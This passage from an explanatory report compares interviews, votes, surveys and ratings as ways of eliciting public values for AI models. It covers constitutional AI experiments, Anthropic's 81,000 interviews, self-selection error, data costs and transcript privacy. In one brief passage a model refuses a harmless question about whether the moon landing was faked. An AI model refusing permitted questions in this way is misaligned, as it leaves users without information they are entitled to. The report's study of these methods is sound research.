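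The raters also compared how harmless the two models were. The scores differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 of 100 comparisons. This measure has different labels in the paper's text and table, so it is unclear which model did better.

Huang and colleagues think the public model scored lower on OpinionQA because it more often declined to give political opinions, probably following the principles about impartiality. The result is less damaging than it looks, because a sample of the public had asked for that impartiality, and it lowers the score on a benchmark based on public opinion.

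The lower bias scores are the clearest measured benefit, but they don't show that the model followed its constitution, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. They did find that some of the two models' replies differed in ways consistent with their constitutions. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow specific principles.

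### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged replies to requests on subjects where opinions differ. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four replies to each and gave short written reasons for the ranking. Participants also rated a list of criteria for a good reply and could add their own. Nobody asked them follow-up questions.

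OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time and differed from them most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may not come from the text. Running the same model without the Spec would have been a useful baseline.

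Researchers tried two ways of using the disagreements to revise the text. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But one researcher can't read the responses of a much larger group.

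OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, including clarifications where people's preferences already fit the Spec's principles, and postponed or rejected others. They also weighed risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it reports no comparison of models trained before and after the changes.

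*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released the criteria from this study as a dataset. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per request, which a language model merged and reworded with human review.

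Shortening the list removed real disagreement. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the American economy, the full list includes a request for balanced arguments and another for a clear, one-sided stance. Both had positive average ratings, but the short list kept only the first. The short lists can still contain conflicting criteria. For a parent who wants to discuss the family's beliefs about being gay with a child, one criterion is to use a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

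The scoring of replies is also open to doubt. GPT-5-Chat's reply to the parent gets full credit for affirming this, even though it leaves a blank for the parent to fill in with the family's belief.

The scoring of the full list gives less weight to criteria that participants wrote themselves, because each was rated only by its author. Each criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater.

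To test whether the criteria predict people's choices, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. A given person preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings, the scores matched the order of about 75 per cent of pairs. The short and full lists did equally well, so the criteria dropped from the short list mattered little for predicting the average ranking, though they may matter more to the people who wrote them. The study did not train a model on the criteria.

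### Whether interviews lead to better models

None of these projects tested whether principles from interviews produce a better model than principles from votes. Klingefjord and colleagues trained no model. Their closest comparison is a demonstration in which a researcher played a parent whose child didn't want to take Ritalin. GPT-4 replied using cards from the moral graph, and Claude 2.1 replied using the most relevant principle from its own constitution. The researchers argue that the cards gave clearer guidance, but the two conversations used different language models, so the principles may not explain the difference.

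The researchers also found that when participants chose which values would be wise for their request, they picked cards from other people's interviews about the same request 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other requests 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The cards may also be general enough to suit almost any request, which would undermine the claim that interviews yield more specific guidance than votes.

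The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a planned project to train an open model on a large synthetic moral graph, and Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, raised $5,550 to generate the data. However, a graph built from synthetic data can't show what interviews with people add.

Huang and colleagues did train models, but they compared the public's principles with a developer's. Researchers could adapt their design to compare interviews with votes. They would randomly assign people to an interview or a vote on the same subjects, write equally long constitutions from the two sets of answers, and train one copy of a model on each. Another sample of the public would then judge the replies without knowing which model produced them.

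### Who decides what a person meant

| Process | Who or what worded the principles | What participants could check |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | A language model | Their own card, and its place between two others |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, then researchers | The statements they voted on, but not the merged versions |
| OpenAI's Model Spec changes | Researchers and a language model | Nothing after they gave their answers |
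| CoVal, short version | Participants and a language model, with human review | New replies, but not the shortened criteria |

Moral Graph Elicitation gave participants the most say over the wording, but their check on it was incomplete. If the language model judged a new card equivalent to an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead. In a later survey, 95 per cent felt that such a card represented them well. But a yes-or-no question can miss objections like that of the woman who wanted her card to apply only to Christians. A person may recognise her value in the card and still object to how a model would use it.

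Votes avoid part of this problem because people see the exact statement they are supporting. But two people can agree with "The AI should be truthful" and mean different things by it, as many PRISM participants did. Researchers then have to guess, without a transcript, what the statement should require of a model.

OpenAI acknowledges that finding out whether a change reflects people's views would require asking them about the change and its effects on the model. For the participant in the abortion interview, this would mean showing her "Faith-anchored personal growth" and the replies it produces for a Christian and for a Muslim, then recording any objection she has as part of the principle.

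## Who takes part: mass interviews compared with sampled surveys

Moral Graph Elicitation and Collective Constitutional AI used participants chosen to resemble the American population. In December 2025, Anthropic instead invited everyone with a personal account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview. In one week it collected 80,508 usable interviews from 159 countries in 70 languages, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* calls this probably the largest qualitative study ever conducted. In the same period, Anthropic also commissioned a conventional survey of 51,993 Americans. The two projects cover a few of the same subjects, so readers can check how far the results depend on who took part and how Anthropic asked the questions.

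### Eighty thousand conversations in a week

Users saw the invitation as a pop-up window inside Claude, according to Dataconomy. Those who accepted chatted with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with instructions for conducting interviews. Anthropic describes how it prepares such a study: researchers set the goals, Claude drafts the questions and the researchers finalise them. Everyone got the same core questions, including these:

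- What was the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?
- If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
- Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?
- Could AI develop in ways that go against your vision or what you value?

The interviewer based its follow-up questions on participants' answers. In the transcript that one participant published in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewer says the conversation will take 10 to 15 minutes. That is about a tenth of the time Park and colleagues spent with each person, and too short to count as a long interview as defined here.

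The total of 80,508 leaves out many people who answered. *Compacting*, by the blogger benn, cites the study's appendix as saying that 112,846 people took the interview and Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of the transcripts, or 29 per cent, as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam improves the data, but removing minimal answers also excludes people who are busy, who find writing hard or who have little to say about AI. OpenResearch, a research organisation, reports a similar problem with open-ended survey questions. More people skip them, the answers vary widely in length and depth, and the people who respond differ systematically from those who don't.

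Claude also did most of the sorting, assigning each person one main wish and any number of concerns. The appendix describes these classifiers as "hand-validated", but that phrase alone doesn't show how often Claude and the human checkers agreed.

The shares also depend on what Claude looked for. It found that 27 per cent of people raised AI's unreliability when answering the question about unwelcome developments, while 37 per cent complained somewhere in the interview that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions. Claude also rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and 67 per cent scored 5 or more. An Anthropic chart labels the other 33 per cent as negative, although they apparently include everyone at the midpoint of 4.

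### From productivity to family

Anthropic reports that many people began by asking for more productivity, but named a different goal when the interviewer asked what this would make possible for them. A wish to automate emails, for example, turned out to be a wish for time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that AI made them more efficient, which had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less effort on clients' problems and read more books.

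This is the step from a preference to a value, since people want fast emails only as a means to something else. A fixed survey question about useful features would have recorded only the preference for fast emails.

The result is less firm than it sounds, because Anthropic gives examples but doesn't count how many people moved from productivity to another wish. The follow-up also encourages that move, since "more productivity" hardly answers what productivity is for. A written form with a second box asking the same thing might have produced the same answers. Everyone talked to the AI interviewer, so the study can't separate the effect of adaptive follow-ups from that of one good question. The randomised experiments described earlier found mixed benefits from follow-ups.

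| Main wish | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* concludes that the most common answer was closer to "give me my life back" than to a request for productivity, which holds only if one combines categories as Anthropic does. The largest single category was doing better work, but Anthropic groups life management, free time and financial independence as "making room for life". Together these come to 34 per cent, against 28 per cent for professional excellence and entrepreneurship.

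The ranking comes from the analysts' grouping as much as from the interviews. Financial independence could as easily be grouped with entrepreneurship, since both concern income. Work and money would then total 37 per cent and room for life 25 per cent. Anthropic has some reason to group financial independence with room for life, because people in East Asia often wanted money to look after their parents.

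### Interview or open-ended survey

Anthropic calls the project a survey in its follow-up report, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude survey* also calls it a survey and adds that the sample has a significant bias. The label suits a project with a fixed list of questions, short conversations and results in percentages.

*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) goes further, arguing that the tool collects qualitative data without doing qualitative research. A human interviewer can change the original questions if they turn out to be the wrong ones, and responds to tone and manner as well as words. The interviewer's background also affects what people disclose. Someone who grew up poor may talk more easily about debt with an interviewer who did too. Good researchers think about this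 influence and describe it in their papers so that readers can allow for it.

Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't publish the prompts behind its follow-up questions. This is their most serious objection for data on values, because a reader can't tell which answers the interviewer encouraged. Their claim that a machine can't hold a real conversation matters less to a developer, who needs to know whether the answers are informative. Expert graders have rated some AI interviews about as highly as human ones.

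Anthropic's researchers thought the absence of a human interviewer helped people open up. In an appendix passage that benn quotes, they say people wrote about grief, mental health crises and money troubles that human researchers rarely hear about, and suggest that people risk little by being vulnerable with a machine. But they had no comparison group interviewed by humans. People who accept an invitation to talk to Claude are also likely to be comfortable confiding in it already.

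The interviews also differed from a survey in that people discussed only the topics that came up. Anthropic wanted to relate worries about work to people's jobs, so Claude had to infer occupations from passing remarks. It could infer career stage for only about half of the participants, and 42 per cent gave no clear sign of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic therefore recommends that researchers confirm the findings with structured surveys.

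benn compares the study with *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project of the late 1990s that covered about 60,000 people. Local teams worked in poor communities for 14 or 15 hours a day and often wrote up their notes until dawn. Researchers in Uzbekistan said that the work had given them a sympathy for their own people that no earlier study had. benn doubts that anybody learns in this way from transcripts that a model has summarised. The projects also recruited in opposite ways. The World Bank's teams went to people who would never have volunteered, whereas a pop-up window in a chatbot reaches only those who already use it.

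### A sampled survey of Americans

The polling company YouGov surveyed Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for the first Anthropic Public Record, published the following June (Anthropic, 2026). It drew a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with quotas for age, gender, education and race. Analysts then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups so that the weighted sample matched the census.

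The quotas and weights correct for those traits, but the participants are not a random sample. They chose to join YouGov's online panel, and may be more interested in technology or in giving their opinions than other people of the same age and education. The stated margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers chance variation only. A simple random sample of 51,993 would have a margin of 0.4 points. Weighting accounts for most of the difference, and makes the survey about as precise as a random sample of 27,000.

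Quotas can also go unfilled. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, but found only 232 in Alaska.

The Americans surveyed could choose three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, with 48 per cent, followed by helping people with disabilities, with 36 per cent. Therapy and relief from loneliness came near the bottom. Seventy-one per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, with support at 79 per cent among Democrats and 68 per cent among Republicans. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about it, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts to do so.

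When people chose their top three measures for the industry, 47 per cent included making companies liable for harm. Answers to a fixed question like this don't show which harms people had in mind.

### Where the questions match

The hopes recorded in the interviews and the survey can't be compared, because the questions differed. The interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal wish, and Claude recorded one wish per person. Survey respondents could give up to three hopes for AI in general. The 9 per cent for societal transformation is therefore not evidence that Claude users care less than other people about curing disease.

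Fears come closer, because both projects recorded as many as a person had.

| Fear | Survey: at least somewhat worried | Interviews: raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss (interviews: jobs and the economy) | 64% | 22% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 56% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 14% |

These three fears rank in the same order in both columns, but the shares in the survey are three to four times as high. Part of the gap comes from who answered, since the survey covered all Americans and the interviews covered Claude users worldwide. The rest comes mainly from the form of the question. The survey listed 20 harms and counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried, while the interviewer named no harms and let people bring up their own.

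The survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from who took part and how much from the question and other differences. In the survey, 64 per cent of Americans worried about job loss, compared with 54 per cent of those who used AI every day at work, who probably resemble Claude users more than the public does. About 25 per cent of the interviewed North Americans raised jobs or the economy. The kind of person therefore explains about 10 points of the 39-point gap, and the question and other differences explain the remaining 29.

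Neither format gives the true level of concern. A list can prompt people to report worries they had never had, and an open question misses worries they would have confirmed if asked. For each harm on the survey's list, at least a quarter of Americans had some concern. In the interviews, only 5 per cent raised bias and discrimination, 4 per cent environmental damage and 3 per cent the effect on democracy. A developer could use the survey to find out how many people would object to something, and the interviews to learn what they already worry about.

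In the interviews, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average participant to say they had seen AI weaken people's thinking, presumably their students'. In the survey, they were also among the occupations most worried about this effect.

The interviews alone might mislead a developer into thinking that fear of job loss grows as people get more out of AI, because they left out people who don't use it. Anthropic found that the more AI had sped up Claude users' work, the more they felt their own jobs were threatened, though people whom AI had slowed down didn't fit this pattern. In the survey, however, people who didn't use AI were the most worried group, with 70 per cent worrying about job loss, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it every day at work. The two results are compatible, because the interview finding concerns a person's own job and the survey finding concerns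 jobs in general.

### Why size does not cure self-selection

With a random sample, the typical error shrinks as more people answer. With volunteers, a second source of error remains however many take part, namely the difference between people who volunteer and people who don't. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng expresses the error of an unweighted average as

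$$\text{error} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

Here f is the share of the target population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is larger when people disagree more. The term ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. If people who like AI are more likely to accept the invitation, ρ is positive for a question about liking AI.

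A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the volunteers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Suppose the target is five billion adults and ρ is 0.001. The 80,508 volunteers are 0.0016 per cent of the target, so f is 0.000016. Dividing f by ρ² (0.000001) gives 16. For that question, the volunteers would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 16 people.

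A correlation of 0.001 sounds negligible. But if exactly half of all adults wanted an assistant to tell grieving people the truth, it would mean that 62 or 63 per cent of the volunteers did. Interviewing ten times as many people with the same leaning wouldn't help, because the result would still be 62 or 63 per cent. (In the formula, ρ would rise to about 0.003 and the effective sample would stay at 16.)

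Using a large survey from before the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400.

The value of ρ differs from question to question, and the Public Record shows how much this can matter. On job loss, the national figure was 64 per cent, but the figure among Americans who use AI every day at work was 54. A researcher who asked only those users would be off by 10 points, an error typical of a random sample of 23 people. On whether the government should be involved, the national figure was 71 per cent, and the figure among those who use AI daily both at work and at home was 74. An error of 3 points is typical of a random sample of about 230. A researcher who had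 only heavy users' answers couldn't know that they were a tolerable guide to the public's views on regulation but a poor guide to its fears.

Selection also complicates comparisons between countries. About 23,000 interviews came from North America and 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa, even though Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly three times as many people. Weighting by population could correct that imbalance, but Claude users in Nigeria might still differ more from their neighbours than Claude users in Canada do. Anthropic found more optimism about AI in poorer countries, and names early adopters' enthusiasm as one possible explanation. Some regional figures also come from few people, such as the claim that 17 per cent of Central Asians had no concerns, which is based on fewer than 500 interviews.

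A developer that wants to serve its existing users can rely on the 80,508 interviews far more than a researcher studying humanity can, though users who ignored the pop-up may still differ from those who accepted. A large number of interviews also helps researchers find rare views, as opposed to measuring how common they are. If one user in a thousand holds a particular objection, about 80 of the interviews should contain it, while a random sample of 1,000 users would miss it more than a third of the time. After finding the objection in the interviews, a researcher could add it to a survey to learn how common it is.

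### Who is missing from long interviews

Recruitment quotas don't guarantee a representative sample when taking part demands a lot. Park and colleagues aimed for 10.6 per cent of the participants in their two-hour interviews to have no high-school degree, but reached only 2.3 per cent, or about 24 people instead of 112. People without a high-school degree may be rarer in online recruitment pools, or may have less time and privacy for a long interview.

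Weighting can restore the group's share by counting each of the 24 answers 4.6 times. This modestly reduces the precision of the whole sample, from that of 1,052 people to that of about 805. Estimates for the group itself are much less precise. Even if the 24 were a random sample of Americans without a high-school degree, an estimate of that group's opinion could be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction. And the 24 probably aren't typical of the group, since most people like them didn't take part.

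OpenResearch combined the two methods in its study of unconditional cash payments, pairing surveys with in-depth interviews of 156 participants, each interviewed six times. Some of the interviews confirmed the patterns in the survey, and others cast doubt on the researchers' reading of them. A developer could go further by surveying a sample first and then inviting a random subset to long interviews. Comparing the survey answers of those who accept with those who decline would show how the two groups differ, at least on the questions in the survey.

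### Filling the gaps with simulations

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by interviewing a few hundred people, simulating each of them and weighting the simulations to match the census. The developer could then put thousands of questions to every simulation, with no refusals. For this purpose, the accuracy of the average answer matters more than that of each individual prediction.

When Park and colleagues built simulations from both interviews and survey answers, the error in the average answer was about as large as expected from a random sample of 25 to 40 people. With demographics alone, it was about as large as expected from 7 to 10 people. A developer with one new question would therefore likely get a better estimate of the average answer from 100 randomly chosen people than from 1,052 simulations. Simulations are more useful when there are too many questions for people to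 answer, such as when thousands of candidate replies need ratings.

These errors also don't include the effect of self-selection, because Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the person it was based on. Any error from recruiting an unrepresentative group would be additional. A developer could try to represent absent groups by simulating people from census data alone, but that relies on demographics, the weakest of the records.

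Running the simulations more often doesn't solve this either. If the developer asks each simulation of the 24 people without a high-school degree the same question 100 times, it will have 2,400 answers, but they will all still be based on what 24 people said.

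## What each source costs in money, time and privacy

A developer who wants to hear from more than 24 people without a high-school degree has to recruit more of them. A single rating can cost as little as ten cents, while half an hour with a professional interviewer can cost more than $150.

### The price of an interview

Deng and colleagues put the cost of a half-hour AI interview at $33.33, of which $10 goes to the participant, $3.33 to the recruitment site Prolific and $20 to the interviewing platform. A professional interviewer charges about $150 for the same half-hour, before the participant's payment and the recruitment fee. A budget of $5,000 therefore buys about 150 AI interviews or 30 with a human interviewer.

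The human interviews cost more than planned. The researchers completed only 24 of the 30 interviews because so many people missed their appointments. They still paid those people for filling in a first questionnaire, the interviewers lost several minutes on each missed appointment, and somebody had to arrange all the appointments. If the 24 interviews used up the whole $5,000, each one cost about $208, compared with the $163 that Deng and colleagues use in their calculations.

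By the study's figures, each customer need cost $19 to find with the AI interviewer, $27 with static interviews and $36 with human interviewers. These averages understate the AI's advantage over human interviewers because they come from 139 AI interviews but only 24 human ones, and later interviews mostly repeat needs that earlier ones revealed. With 24 interviews each, the cost per need was about $7 for the AI and $36 for the humans.

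The cost of the static interviews looks too high because it includes the same $20 platform fee, even though no AI asked questions. With a free recording tool, a static interview would cost about $13, or about $11 per need.

Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the first wave of their study, which included the two-hour interview, the surveys, the games and the experiments. Participants earned another $30 for the second wave, which repeated everything except the interview, plus up to $10 in bonuses from the games in each wave. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first wave and 1,052 finished the second. Excluding bonuses and the firm's own fee, payments at these rates come to about $119,000, or $113 for each person in the final sample.

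The surveys, games and experiments took a median of 55 minutes, less than half as long as the two-hour interview. Interviews and survey answers predicted responses to the General Social Survey equally well, so the survey was the better use of participants' time for that purpose. But a shorter interview might have done nearly as well as the full one.

### The price of a rating or a survey answer

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that a preference rating costs 10 to 70 cents per pair of replies and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 scores for single replies, or about 17 cents per judgement. They paid $18 an hour, which works out to just over half a minute per judgement.

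Other estimates are higher. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents from the rates of a labelling service that charged by the number of words to read. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, calculated by dividing the wage bill of a 2022 project by the number of records it produced.

Cheap ratings can also come from a narrow range of people. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project used fewer than 20 trained annotators over about nine months. Keeping the same few people saves on recruitment and training, and may be harmless when they are checking facts. But if they are judging how to speak to bereaved people, the reward model learns the values of that small group.

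Ratings from language models are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues produced synthetic examples, including the conversation and the judgement, for 1 to 2 cents each. They trained models on human or synthetic data and measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. On helpfulness, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars spent, while human data became competitive only at $13,000.

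Training on a small number of human ratings could make a model worse. When one model learned to summarise from 230 human-rated examples, at an estimated cost of $300, its win rate fell from 41 to 20 per cent. It needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover. However, a language model judged the results, and the tasks were general helpfulness and summarising, where values probably matter less than they do in questions about religion or abortion. A synthetic rating is a model's judgement, so a developer still has to ask people whether they agree with it.

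The price of a survey depends partly on how the survey company finds respondents. In a probability sample, the company chooses whom to invite at random. The research organisation RAND selects households for its American Life Panel at random from a list of all addresses in the United States, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. ICPSR's *American Life Panel (ALP)* notes that RAND also provides computers and internet access to members who need them. RAND charges $19,500 for a five-minute survey of 1,000 adults and $37,000 for a ten-minute one.

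A developer with only a few questions can add them to an omnibus, a questionnaire that several clients share. RAND charges $2,000 per question for 2,000 adults, or $1 per answer, with a minimum of three questions. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Omnibus* (2024), which also recruits by address, lists $1,000 per question for 1,000 adults, also $1 per answer, and $750 per question from the sixth onwards.

YouGov's *Business inquiries* page lists an entry fee of $300 plus $500 per question for 1,000 adults, so three questions cost $1,800, compared with $3,000 at Ipsos. YouGov's panel members volunteer, whereas Ipsos recruits by invitation, which reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can ignore an invitation. Ipsos expects 55 to 60 per cent of the panel members it contacts to complete its monthly surveys.

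| Source of data | Price | What $5,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings, *Peering Through Preferences* | $0.17 each | 30,000 ratings |
| Preference ratings, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 each | 3,800 ratings |
| Survey of a volunteer panel, YouGov | $300, plus $500 per question | 9 questions to 1,000 people |
| Survey of a probability sample, Ipsos | $1,000 per question | 5 questions to 1,000 people |
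| Half-hour AI interview, Deng and colleagues | $33.33 | 150 interviews |
| Two-hour AI interview with surveys, Park and colleagues | $60 | 83 people |
| Half-hour human interview, Deng and colleagues | $163.33 | 30 interviews |

The survey companies' prices include recruitment and basic results, whereas the figures for ratings and for the two-hour interview cover little more than payments to participants.

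### More people or more questions

Any budget forces a choice between asking many people a little and asking fewer people a lot. Suppose a developer wants to know how strongly American adults prefer frankness, averaged over many awkward situations. Recruiting a person costs c₀ and each question costs c₁. If n people answer m questions each, the total cost is

$$C = n\,(c_0 + m\,c_1)$$

The estimate has two sources of error. People differ from each other in how much frankness they want on average, with a variance of σ_b². Each person's answers also vary from one situation to the next, with a variance of σ_w². If everyone gets their own random selection of situations, the variance of the estimated average is

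$$V = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{n}$$

More people reduce both kinds of error, but more questions per person reduce only the second. To find the best balance, we can replace n with C/(c₀ + m·c₁) and multiply out:

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\left(c_0\sigma_b^2 + c_1\sigma_w^2 + m\,c_1\sigma_b^2 + \frac{c_0\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with the number of questions and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

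$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

If recruitment costs $3, a question costs 10 cents and the two variances are equal, m is the square root of 30, or about 5.5. The table shows what different choices would achieve with $1,000. The error is in units of the standard deviation between people.

| Questions per person | People | Answers in total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
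| 1 | 323 | 323 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 286 | 1,430 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 278 | 1,668 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 77 | 7,700 | 0.115 |

Asking 77 people 100 questions each gives the developer more than five times as many answers as asking a larger group five questions each, but a much less accurate average, because the developer mostly learns more about the same 77 people.

Actual survey prices can favour even shorter questionnaires. RAND's prices for 1,000 adults work out at $2 per person, plus $3.50 for each minute that person spends answering. If people answer five questions a minute, each question costs 70 cents per person, and the best number of questions to ask each person is between one and two. RAND doesn't sell standalone surveys that short, so the three-question omnibus is the closest option.

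The formula doesn't apply when a developer wants to model individuals. The error in the estimate for one person is σ_w/√m, however many other people take part. When the variances are equal, the error is 0.45 standard deviations with five questions and 0.22 with 20. A person's answers to five questions about frankness are also weak evidence of their views on religion, so each new topic needs its own questions. Spending two hours with one person can therefore make sense, although the gains diminish as the transcript gets longer.

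The formula also doesn't help find concerns that the developer hasn't thought of, because it applies only to a question that has already been chosen. If 2 per cent of people have such a concern and all of them would mention it in an interview, it has a 95 per cent chance of coming up at least once in 150 AI interviews, but only a 45 per cent chance in 30 human ones. Human interviewers would have to be about five times as good at drawing it out to make up for doing fewer interviews.

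A single open-ended survey question could do nearly as well. YouGov charges the same $500 for one, so 1,000 typed answers cost $800 including the entry fee. Even if only a tenth of the people with the objection wrote it down, the developer would have an 86 per cent chance of finding it at least once. The developer would know the objection exists, but might need interviews to understand it.

### The work after collection

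A survey company can deliver a table of results within days, but somebody has to read each interview. The participants in the study by Park and colleagues spoke about 6.8 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 455 hours to read them, or more than 11 working weeks, not counting the interviewer's questions. Open-ended survey answers create similar work on a smaller scale, and Ipsos charges extra to sort them into categories.

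Language models can do the reading, but researchers then have to check the results. Simulations also cost more with each question. Park and colleagues included the person's whole transcript in every prompt and asked at most four questions at a time, so the model had to process each transcript at least 45 times to answer the survey's 177 multiple-choice questions. Storing the processed transcript between prompts can reduce this cost.

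Park and colleagues advise collecting such detailed data only for simulations that will serve many purposes. As a rough comparison, paying 1,052 people $60 each costs about $63,000. At Ipsos' prices, the same money would pay for a survey of nearly 80 questions with 1,000 people. A developer who has fewer questions and only wants the average answers would do better to survey people directly.

### Why transcripts are hard to share

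A few ordinary facts are enough to identify somebody. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so it takes 28 bits of information to single one out. A town with one adult in 10,000 provides 13 bits, an occupation shared by one in 1,000 provides 10, and a year of birth provides about 6. If the three facts are independent, they total about 29 bits, which is enough to identify one person, and a life story contains dozens more such facts.

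Survey answers and ratings carry some of the same risk. A person's answers to 177 questions are probably unique, but a stranger usually has no other data to match them with. When such data exist, the person can be identified. Wen and Li (2026) recall in *AgentDoxx* that researchers identified Netflix users by comparing their supposedly anonymous film ratings with public ones on another website. Transcripts are riskier because people describe jobs, projects and events that others have often written about online.

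In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that widely available AI tools could link several of the interviews with scientists to particular publications, and in some cases to a single person. In several instances, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the details that made a project recognisable, so follow-ups can make a transcript harder to anonymise as well as more informative.

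Some participants had reason to care about being identified, because they had doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that their employers or journals might not allow. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured participants in the largest group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which some may have taken as a promise of anonymity.

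Removing names isn't enough to make a transcript anonymous. Wen and Li used synthetic interviews based on public information about real people, and most of the transcripts that AI tools could identify remained identifiable after the researchers masked names and similar details. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, but a transcript with an invented job and family wouldn't help much to predict what the person thinks.

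Park and colleagues kept their transcripts private. They spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They replaced names with pseudonyms, but warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the same data. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask the researchers to delete their data. A public release would make that promise impossible to keep, because the researchers could not delete copies that others had downloaded.

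Withholding the transcripts protects the participants but makes the study harder to check. Outside researchers can get only the survey answers, so they can't see whether the model misread a transcript, look for overlaps with the survey that the screening missed, or test how much a newer model would learn from the same conversations.

Independent researchers can still repeat the study with the published code, but they would have to recruit and pay new participants, and any difference in the results could come from the new sample. It would be cheaper to let researchers run their own tests on the university's computers and take away only the totals, if the participants' consent allows it.
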